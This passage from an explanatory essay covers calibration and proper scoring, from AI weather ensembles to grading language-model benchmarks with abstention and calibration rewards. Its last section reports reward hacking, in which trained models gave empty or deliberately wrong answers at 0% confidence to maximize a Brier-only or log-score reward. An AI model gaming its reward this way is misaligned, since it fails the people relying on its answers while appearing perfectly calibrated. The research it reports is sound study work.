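The first compares spread with error. If the members and the outcome come from the same distribution with variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is σ²(1 + 1/M). For a large ensemble, the typical spread should therefore match the typical error of the average. The spread/skill ratio is the spread, measured as standard deviation, divided by the root-mean-square error of the average. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence and one above 1 underconfidence.

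An evaluator can apply this check to any numerical question. Suppose she asks a model for the populations of 200 towns, 20 times each. If its answers for a town typically vary by 5% but their average is typically off by 20%, the ratio of variation to error is about 0.25, and the variation greatly understates how wrong the model may be. She needs many questions because the average of even a well-calibrated set of answers will sometimes be very close to the true value and sometimes far from it.

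The second check uses a rank histogram. For each forecast, the evaluator sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls among them. With nine members there are ten possible positions, and a calibrated ensemble's outcomes should fall in each about 10% of the time. The chart of these counts should therefore be flat:

- A U shape means that too many outcomes fall near or beyond the extremes, so the ensemble has too little spread.
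- A hump in the middle means that it has too much.
- A slope means that the forecasts are systematically too high or too low.

Even with a perfectly calibrated nine-member ensemble, the outcome will fall outside the ensemble's range 20% of the time, so such an outcome is not in itself a failure. A flat histogram doesn't prove calibration either. Pic and colleagues note that the histogram should also be flat within each kind of forecast situation, because opposite errors can cancel when the evaluator pools all the forecasts.

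### AI weather models

AI weather forecasting is a large-scale test of these ideas. The first generation of models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned from past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere with the smallest squared error. Their forecasts were accurate but blurry, and the blur increased the further ahead they went.

For example, suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and a storm is coded as 1 and no storm as 0. A forecast that puts the storm in town A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, because it then predicts a storm that doesn't happen and misses one that does. Its average error is 1. A forecast of half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.5, so squared-error training favours it, even though half a storm in each town can't happen.

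Blurring can also bias anything calculated from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, and so is the speed calculated from that average. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast substantially underestimated wind speeds.

Running a blurry model many times does not produce a good ensemble. Price and colleagues ran GraphCast from varied starting conditions and added random variation to increase the spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, with spread/skill ratios below 1 and U-shaped rank histograms. It had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead.

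GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion instead. It refines random noise step by step into one possible future state of the weather, then repeats this with new noise to produce another. Its individual forecasts stay sharp even 15 days ahead, but their average is blurry, like GraphCast's forecasts. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a better CRPS than the physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Its spread/skill ratios were usually close to 1.

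ECMWF trained an AI ensemble on the almost fair CRPS, using only two or four members at a time. Lang and colleagues found improvements of about 5–20% over the physics-based ensemble for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, though results were worse higher up. The model has much the same design as an earlier ECMWF model trained on squared error, but it kept the fine detail that the earlier model lost as its forecasts went further ahead. Comparing these two models gives better evidence about the effect of the training score than comparing AI models with physics-based ones, which differ in many other ways.

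A good training score did not guarantee calibration in use. ECMWF's AI ensemble had too much spread for some variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues think the likely cause is the varied starting conditions, which ECMWF had designed for its less accurate physics-based ensemble. ECMWF put a version with 51 forecasts per run into operation on July 1, 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report that this version improves on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, but they still list excess spread among its limitations.

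#### Scoring each place separately

Training on the CRPS usually means scoring the forecast at each location and averaging the results. This can miss how places vary together. Suppose two neighbouring valleys are either both wet or both dry, with equal probability. An ensemble that chooses the weather in each valley independently correctly gives each a 50% chance of rain, so its location-by-location CRPS is as good as possible. But it gives only a 25% chance of rain in both valleys, when the true chance is 50%, and that error matters to someone managing a river fed by both.

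Google DeepMind's next model, FGN, largely avoided this problem through its design. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained it on the fair CRPS with two samples at a time. Each forecast contains about 87 million values, but all the randomness in a forecasting step comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe. They suggest that this constraint makes learning how locations vary together the easiest way to get every location right. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. It also did better on averages over whole regions, where errors in how locations vary together would show up.

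The design comes with no guarantee, and some FGN forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns. Another solution is to change the score. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes a multi-scale score that smooths the maps to different degrees to separate large weather patterns from small ones, then scores each scale. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) explains that this lets developers target particular scales and reduce spurious variation.

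ECMWF has since adopted this approach. According to its *AIFS ENS v2*, the version that went into operation on May 12, 2026 replaced the almost fair CRPS with a multi-scale score. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues credit this and other changes with reducing artefacts in the forecasts.

#### The position in late 2026

Ensemble scores now guide the training of leading AI weather models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a September successor that uses the FGN design and learns directly from satellite and weather-station observations. The measured improvement in its CRPS for rain and snow depended heavily on which data Google treated as the truth. It was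 up to 60% over the baselines when checked against satellite estimates, but only up to 10% against rain gauges at early lead times.

On December 4, ECMWF announced an experimental AI ensemble for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, trained much like its operational AI ensemble. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the experimental ensemble matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

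The reference used for scoring can also bias the check on spread. Evaluators usually compare weather forecasts with a single best estimate of the actual weather, which has its own errors. Price and colleagues point out that this favours too little spread in forecasts for the next few hours, because an ensemble that ignored uncertainty about the current weather would score best. An answer key that presents a disputed answer as certain likewise favours too little spread in an AI model's sampled answers.

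### Proper scores for generated text

Language models already learn from a proper score, the log score. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of a text and is scored on the probability it gave to the piece that followed. The log score needs only that one probability, whereas the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of all the alternatives, and there are far too many possible texts to list.

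Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoided this problem by applying the Brier score to each next piece of text separately, where the alternatives are the entries in the model's vocabulary. They also tested the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. When they trained models from scratch, the log score worked best and the Brier score worst, but switching to the Brier or spherical score for later training often helped. On English-to-German translation, the Brier score raised the 2023 model LLaMA-7B from 25.4 to 29.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The larger LLaMA-13B gained only 0.2.

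These results provide little evidence about honest spread. For translation and summarization, the team searched for high-probability text instead of sampling randomly, and graded the output on its overlap with reference texts. The paper leaves open whether the new scores could measure a language model's calibration.

Later work moved towards scores that need only samples. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) trained an image generator on the energy score, which extends the CRPS from single numbers to vectors (lists of numbers) and needs just two samples for an unbiased estimate. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduced BrierLM, a strictly proper measure for language models that doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

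### Grouping answers by meaning

Scores based on the exact text count different wordings of the same answer as different answers. An evaluator who cares about facts can instead sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the CRPS formula with a distance of 0 between answers in the same group and 1 between answers in different groups. For a question with two possible answers, this gives the Brier score. With more than two, it gives half of Brier's original sum over all the options.

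The fair version works with as few as two samples per question.

| Two sampled answers | Average distance from the correct answer | Half the distance between the samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two different wrong answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One right answer and one wrong one score as well as two right ones, though a consistency test would fail the mixed pair. The heavy penalty for repeating a wrong answer makes up for this leniency over many questions. If a model is calibrated and gives its favoured answer a 70% chance on yes-or-no questions, honest sampling has an expected score of 0.21, against 0.30 for giving the favoured answer every time (lower is better). The two answers must be sampled independently, because a model that could see its first answer would always give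 the opposite one second and score a perfect 0.

#### Many valid wordings

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília. The correct answer is Rio de Janeiro. The model says "Rio" three times, "Rio de Janeiro" three times, "Salvador" three times and "São Paulo" once. If the evaluator counts "Rio" and "Rio de Janeiro" as the same answer, the average distance from the correct answer is 0.4 and half the average distance between different samples is 0.3, so the fair score is 0.1. If she requires an exact match with "Rio de Janeiro", the score rises to 0.3, which penalizes the model for varying its wording even though its uncertainty about the city is the same.

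If the request is "Name a river in Brazil", scoring against the reference answer "the Amazon" would penalize every other Brazilian river, so the evaluator should mark each answer right or wrong instead.

Longer answers combine several facts, and scoring each fact separately repeats the problem of the two valleys. Suppose a model is unsure whether a treaty was signed in Rio in 1912 or in Salvador in 1935. Samples that pair 1912 with Salvador could still include each date and each city in the right proportions. The evaluator has to score the date and city together to detect the error.

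#### No natural distance

Sentence meanings have no obvious distance between them, as temperatures do, and a poor choice of distance can make the score improper. Suppose the model thinks Rio and Salvador are equally likely, and a judge counts "a port on the Brazilian coast" as equivalent to either. Honest sampling has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Giving the vague answer every time scores a perfect 0 because it always matches the correct answer, so training on this score would teach the model to be vague.

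To prevent this, the judge can treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. "Rio" implies "a port on the Brazilian coast", but not the reverse, so the vague answer gets its own group and counts as wrong. The evaluator should also put every answer in exactly one group. Otherwise, small inconsistencies in the judge's decisions can let a new answer match several incompatible ones.

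A distance with intermediate values can give partial credit for near misses. For dates, the number of years between two answers works well and gives the ordinary CRPS. For sentences, a designer could use software to turn each answer into a vector and apply the energy score. That score is strictly proper for the vectors, but not necessarily for the meanings. If "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have similar vectors, swapping one for the other will barely change the score.

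#### Samples that do not reflect belief

The spread of a language model's sampled answers depends partly on settings unrelated to what it knows, such as temperature. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a 70% chance at temperature 1.0. "Yes" will make up about 84% of its samples at temperature 0.5 and about 60% at 2.0. If 70% is the correct probability, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 at temperature 1.0 to 0.23 at 0.5 and 0.22 at 2.0. Evaluators should therefore report the temperature with any score based on samples, and compare models only after choosing a suitable setting for each.

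Training can also stop a model's sampled answers from reflecting its beliefs. A model rewarded only for correct answers may give the same answer 20 times to a question it is unsure about. Rewording the prompt may add some variation, but GraphCast's overconfidence shows that varying the input does not necessarily produce the right amount.

A developer can test the spread of sampled answers against real outcomes by adjusting the temperature on one set of questions until the score is as good as possible, then checking the result on another set. She can also ask the model to state its confidence, and compute Brier scores for both that confidence and the share of samples that agree with the answer. If the stated confidence scores better, it is the better guide to the model's uncertainty. Some developers also train models to list several answers with a probability for each, so the user sees the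 whole distribution in one reply.

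## Grading benchmark answers when a model may abstain

Most AI benchmarks ask for a single answer and mark it right or wrong. A model that is unsure can give its best guess or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Which choice scores better depends on how the benchmark grades errors and abstentions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong grading has the same flaw as the usual training reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both give a guess a higher expected score than an abstention whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 chance of naming a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds whatever the model believes about which answer is right. If one of the possible answers must be right, the model has to give at least one of them some chance,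 so guessing that answer is better than abstaining.

The paper uses this result to explain why models continue to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Hallucinations begin in the first stage of training because some facts in the training text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which the model could work out the ones it has not learned. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

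Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose models and methods partly by benchmark scores, which favour guessing. Kalai and his co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions), gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest abstention.

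The survey shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. It does support the paper's main practical point that a few special tests for hallucination will not change much while most well-known benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are graded.

### Grading with a confidence threshold

Their proposal is to add a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's belief in its answer is q, answering has an expected grade of

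q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model's confidence in its answer is q, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t). Answering therefore raises the expected score when q is above t and lowers it when q is below t.

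| Belief that the answer is right | Expected grade for answering | Expected grade for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

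An evaluator who wants to avoid negative marks can instead give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each grade and dividing by 1 − t turns these into the first version's grades of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so both versions create the same incentives.

Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point means that a random guess scores zero on average, which corresponds to t = 0.2. Kalai and colleagues mention several exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Those exams state the rule to students in advance, but most AI benchmarks that penalize errors have not stated it to the model.

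### Why the threshold has to be stated

Which of two models ranks first can depend on a hidden threshold. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Given no instructions about grading, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. The table applies three thresholds to these answers.

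| Threshold | Penalty per error | GPT-5-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

The older model has higher plain accuracy, but the newer one scores higher once the threshold passes about 0.08. At the two higher thresholds, a program that always abstained would outscore both.

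The accuracy column doesn't show which model knows more. When the team told both models to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's lead in that column had come from guessing more often.

If the evaluator doesn't disclose the penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 60% confident in its answer can't determine whether to give it or abstain. Its score then depends partly on whether its developers happened to train it for a similar penalty. If the prompt states the confidence threshold t for answering, a single model can in principle score best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains.

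The right value of t depends on the use. Suppose a right answer saves a clerk 5 minutes compared with looking it up, and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to fix. An error then loses nine times as much time as a right answer saves, so the penalty should be 9 and the threshold 0.9. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which usually does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding new features. If a test suite will catch the failures easily, a threshold near zero is reasonable.

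Kalai and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that matching every penalty to real harms is impractical. They argue that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if the evaluator picks it at random. An arbitrary threshold is enough to compare how well models control their guessing, but someone choosing a model for a particular job still needs results at a threshold that fits it.

### Whether models respond to an announced penalty

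A stated penalty has no effect on a model that ignores it. The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. It also tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, gives its first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The table shows average scores per question with and without this method.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1, not announced | Same, with check | Penalty of 1, announced | Same, with check |
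|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score on plain accuracy, so a developer who follows that score would leave it out. Grading with a penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worthwhile, because the check then raises every model's score whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty.

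Even without the check, announcing the penalty raised every model's score, most of all Grok 4's, from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues (2026) treat this as evidence of strong overconfidence. It also responds to the objection that models may ignore penalties, because the test is meant to give models that do so a bad score.

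Smaller and older models can be much worse at abstaining when a prompt allows it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbes and asked how much they knew about each. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species, but about a third of the replies claimed some knowledge of the invented microbe. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The prompt stated no penalty for wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how models respond to a confidence threshold. Invented names also can't show whether a cautious model would wrongly reply "NA" about real species.

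Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but guess otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Evaluators can therefore run one test that states the rule, to measure whether the model can control its guessing, and another that applies a penalty suited to the intended use without announcing it, to measure what the model does by default.

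### Abstaining too often

Penalties for errors might also produce models that decline questions they could have answered. The threshold grade discourages this. At t = 0.75, a model with a belief of 0.9 in its answer gives up 0.6 points on average each time it abstains. But a low error rate can hide excessive abstention, so an evaluator has to check for it directly.

A grader can check whether a model abstains too often by asking the declined questions again with an instruction to guess, then counting how many answers are right. If the model declined a group of questions at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 but gets 90% of them right when told to guess, it was abstaining too often. If it gets 30% right, it was justified in declining most of them.

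The SimpleQA results allow a rough version of this check. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions when given no instructions and on 1.5% when told to guess, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining kept it from leading on accuracy, but on average its abstentions were justified at any threshold above 0.09.

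Claude Opus 4.5 also seems to have withheld some correct answers. Judging by its scores, it abstained on about 33% of questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. By the same reasoning, at least 27% of its extra answers were right. Abstaining was therefore a mistake for a user who wanted a best guess however uncertain it was, but probably not for one who would only act on an answer more likely right than wrong. Either model may still have declined individual questions on which it was quite sure, which these averages would not show.

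### Detail that a single threshold discards

At t = 0.75, a model with a belief of 0.76 and one with a belief of 0.99 both do best to answer, and they receive the same grade if they are right. So the threshold grade, like plain accuracy, is proper but not strictly proper. It doesn't reward a model for misreporting which side of the threshold its belief is on, or for reporting that belief more precisely.

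Grading answers as right, wrong or abstain leaves no category for a partly informative reply. A model with high confidence that someone was born in autumn, but low confidence in any particular date, may have to choose between a risky guess and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call the three categories a "false trichotomy", but defend them as an improvement on just right and wrong.

Asking each question at several confidence thresholds recovers detail that a single threshold loses. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence in the answer should lie between 0.75 and 0.9. Over many such questions, between 75% and 90% of its answers should be right. An evaluator can check this without asking the model for a probability, and can also look for contradictions, such as answering a question at 0.9 but abstaining at 0.5. Kalai and colleagues call a model that passes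 such tests behaviourally calibrated. Averaging the grade over all thresholds gives a strictly proper score, which can serve as a training reward.

Grading a model at several thresholds also shows more about abstention than its calibration error does. The 2026 paper notes that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives the user only false answers.

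#### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, tries to recover the lost detail in another way. The Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to all the options on a multiple-choice question, with "I don't know" added as one of them. In its default form,

DCS = (probability on the right answer − probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know").

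The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, and full abstention scores 0. Users can weight right and wrong answers differently, which moves the threshold for answering.

Burns compares two models that each assign 40% probability to the right answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Their accuracy is the same, because each gives the right answer more probability than any other option.

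Burns applied the score to 12 existing benchmarks and six models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. All six models scored below zero on six of the benchmarks. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678.

Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of widespread overconfidence, but they also depend on the number of options. A model with no relevant information that spread its probability evenly across the options and "I don't know" would score 0 with two options, −0.32 with four and −0.66 with ten. DialoGPT-Medium, the oldest and smallest model, scored close to this on MMLU, which has four options (−0.34), and MMLU-Pro, which has ten (−0.62). Every model scored slightly above zero on COPA and PIQA, which have two options. A negative score on a test with many options can therefore result from spreading probability across them for lack of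 information, as well as from overconfidence.

The DCS is not a proper score. Suppose a model believes that its favourite answer is right with probability q. Let it put a total probability S on that answer and the rest on "I don't know". Its score is S² if the answer is right and −S² if it is wrong, so it expects

S² × (2q − 1).

Moving some of S to a less likely answer only lowers the expected score. The best choice is S = 1 (complete certainty) if q is above 0.5 and S = 0 (complete abstention) if q is below 0.5. With two options and a belief of 0.7 in one of them, honestly reporting 70% and 30% gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.40.

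A model that maximized the DCS would therefore behave exactly as it would under the threshold grade at t = 0.5. It would either commit fully or abstain fully, so the distribution that the score is meant to examine would contain no detail beyond that choice. Changing the weights would move the threshold, but the model would still either commit fully or abstain fully.

Burns acknowledges that the score is not proper and defends this by arguing that benchmark questions have settled answers. Unlike tomorrow's rain, the capital of Australia is not a matter of chance, so it would be meaningless to ask how often each option is correct. But a proper score concerns the model's belief, and a model can be unsure of a settled fact. An evaluator can still check the calibration of such beliefs over many questions.

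The DCS can still help describe models not trained on it, particularly when an evaluator wants to know whether unsure models answer wrongly or say "I don't know". But using it as a training reward or leaderboard target would teach models to express false certainty about every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

### How current benchmarks treat abstention

The main benchmarks have changed since the 2025 survey, but most still give no credit for admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine evaluations in its current Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking. Several give credit for a task only if the model's work passes every test. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, prompts models to give a confidence score with each answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. Of the nine, only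 AA-Omniscience has a published scoring rule that explicitly ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, in October 2026, after dropping questions that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public, correcting some others and adding new ones. A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

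The main AA-Omniscience result is the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. This is the threshold grade at t = 0.5. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. When the first version appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The two versions use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

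#### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The benchmark's third figure is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is then about 12/21, or 57%, though only about 13% of its answers were wrong.

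The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate is not evidence of knowledge and means little without the model's accuracy.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of those 30, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%.

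The Intelligence Index uses the hallucination rate instead of the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions per 100 questions, a model gets 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points from the two parts. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it had declined, it would get 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0 points, so knowing more would slightly lower its index score.

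The combination also creates a confidence threshold for answering that no model can work out from the question. For a model with a hallucination rate of 50%, answering one more question raises the index only if the model's confidence in its answer is above about 0.53 when its accuracy is 30%, or about 0.67 when its accuracy is 50%. Penalizing wrong answers as a share of *all* questions would fix both faults. With the same weights of 10 and 5, the threshold would be one-third for every model, and the evaluator could state it in the prompt.

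## Designing rewards for accurate confidence

Benchmark designers can tell a model a confidence threshold and check whether it answers. In training, designers can go further by having the model state its confidence as a number and scoring that number. But the same training also shapes the model's answers. Even if reporting honest confidence maximizes the reward for any given answer, the model can still sometimes get a higher reward by giving a worse answer.

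### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues call their solution Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence c between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

The model therefore gains 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and loses c² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, it gains 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. At 20% confidence, it gains 0.36 or loses 0.04.

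If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the honest report earns the highest average reward, p². *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives the same value. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most on average by giving its most likely answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

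The square also rewards a model for telling easy questions from hard ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question earns an average of 0.36. If it can tell that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, it earns (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The gain of 0.09 is the variance of its beliefs, as with the Brier score alone.

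On very hard questions, however, an average reward of p² weakens the incentive to improve. Raising the chance of success, p, from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the average correctness reward but only 0.0003 to p². A designer can restore much of the incentive by doubling the correctness term. The average reward for an honest report is then p + p², and reporting a confidence of p still maximizes the reward.

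### When a deliberately wrong answer earns most

If a designer who cares only about calibration drops the correctness term and keeps the Brier penalty, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, that is −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward.

Damani and colleagues tested this reward on a model they had already trained to answer correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score and expected calibration error were both a perfect 0.

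Keeping the correctness term but replacing the Brier penalty with the log score causes a similar problem. The honest report now earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, again earns a higher reward.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness alone | Brier alone | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and log score |
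|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table gives the expected reward for an honest report. In the last column, the reward falls until the chance of being correct reaches about 27%, and it stays below zero until about 65%. A model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct would do better to be wrong on purpose.

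Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. For every stated confidence p, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the penalty for stating p when right minus the penalty for stating p when wrong. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Doubling the Brier term to emphasize calibration would break the condition. An honest report would then have an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

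For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus satisfies the condition. But a larger bonus makes the problem much smaller. With a bonus of 5, the expected reward falls only until p reaches 0.7%.

The team demonstrated the log-score failure with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with 0% confidence. A model trained with the log score chose the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time.

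The log-score version did not collapse in this way on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several steps. It got 59.5% right, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may also have mattered, since the game gave the model a way out that it would otherwise have had to discover. However, the experiment with the Brier penalty alone showed that models can discover it themselves.

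### Results in and out of the training domain

To create real uncertainty, the team removed both of the paragraphs needed to answer a third of the HotpotQA questions, one of the two for another third, and neither for the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions, with 32 attempts at each. The model had to analyze in writing what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. The training algorithm usually divides rewards by their standard deviation, but the team left this step out because they thought doing so might help the model learn from extreme errors of confidence.

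They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with adding two separate confidence estimators to the correctness-trained model. One was a classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether an answer was right. The other was a linear probe, a simple formula that makes the same prediction from the first model's internal activations. They tested on HotpotQA questions, supplied with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

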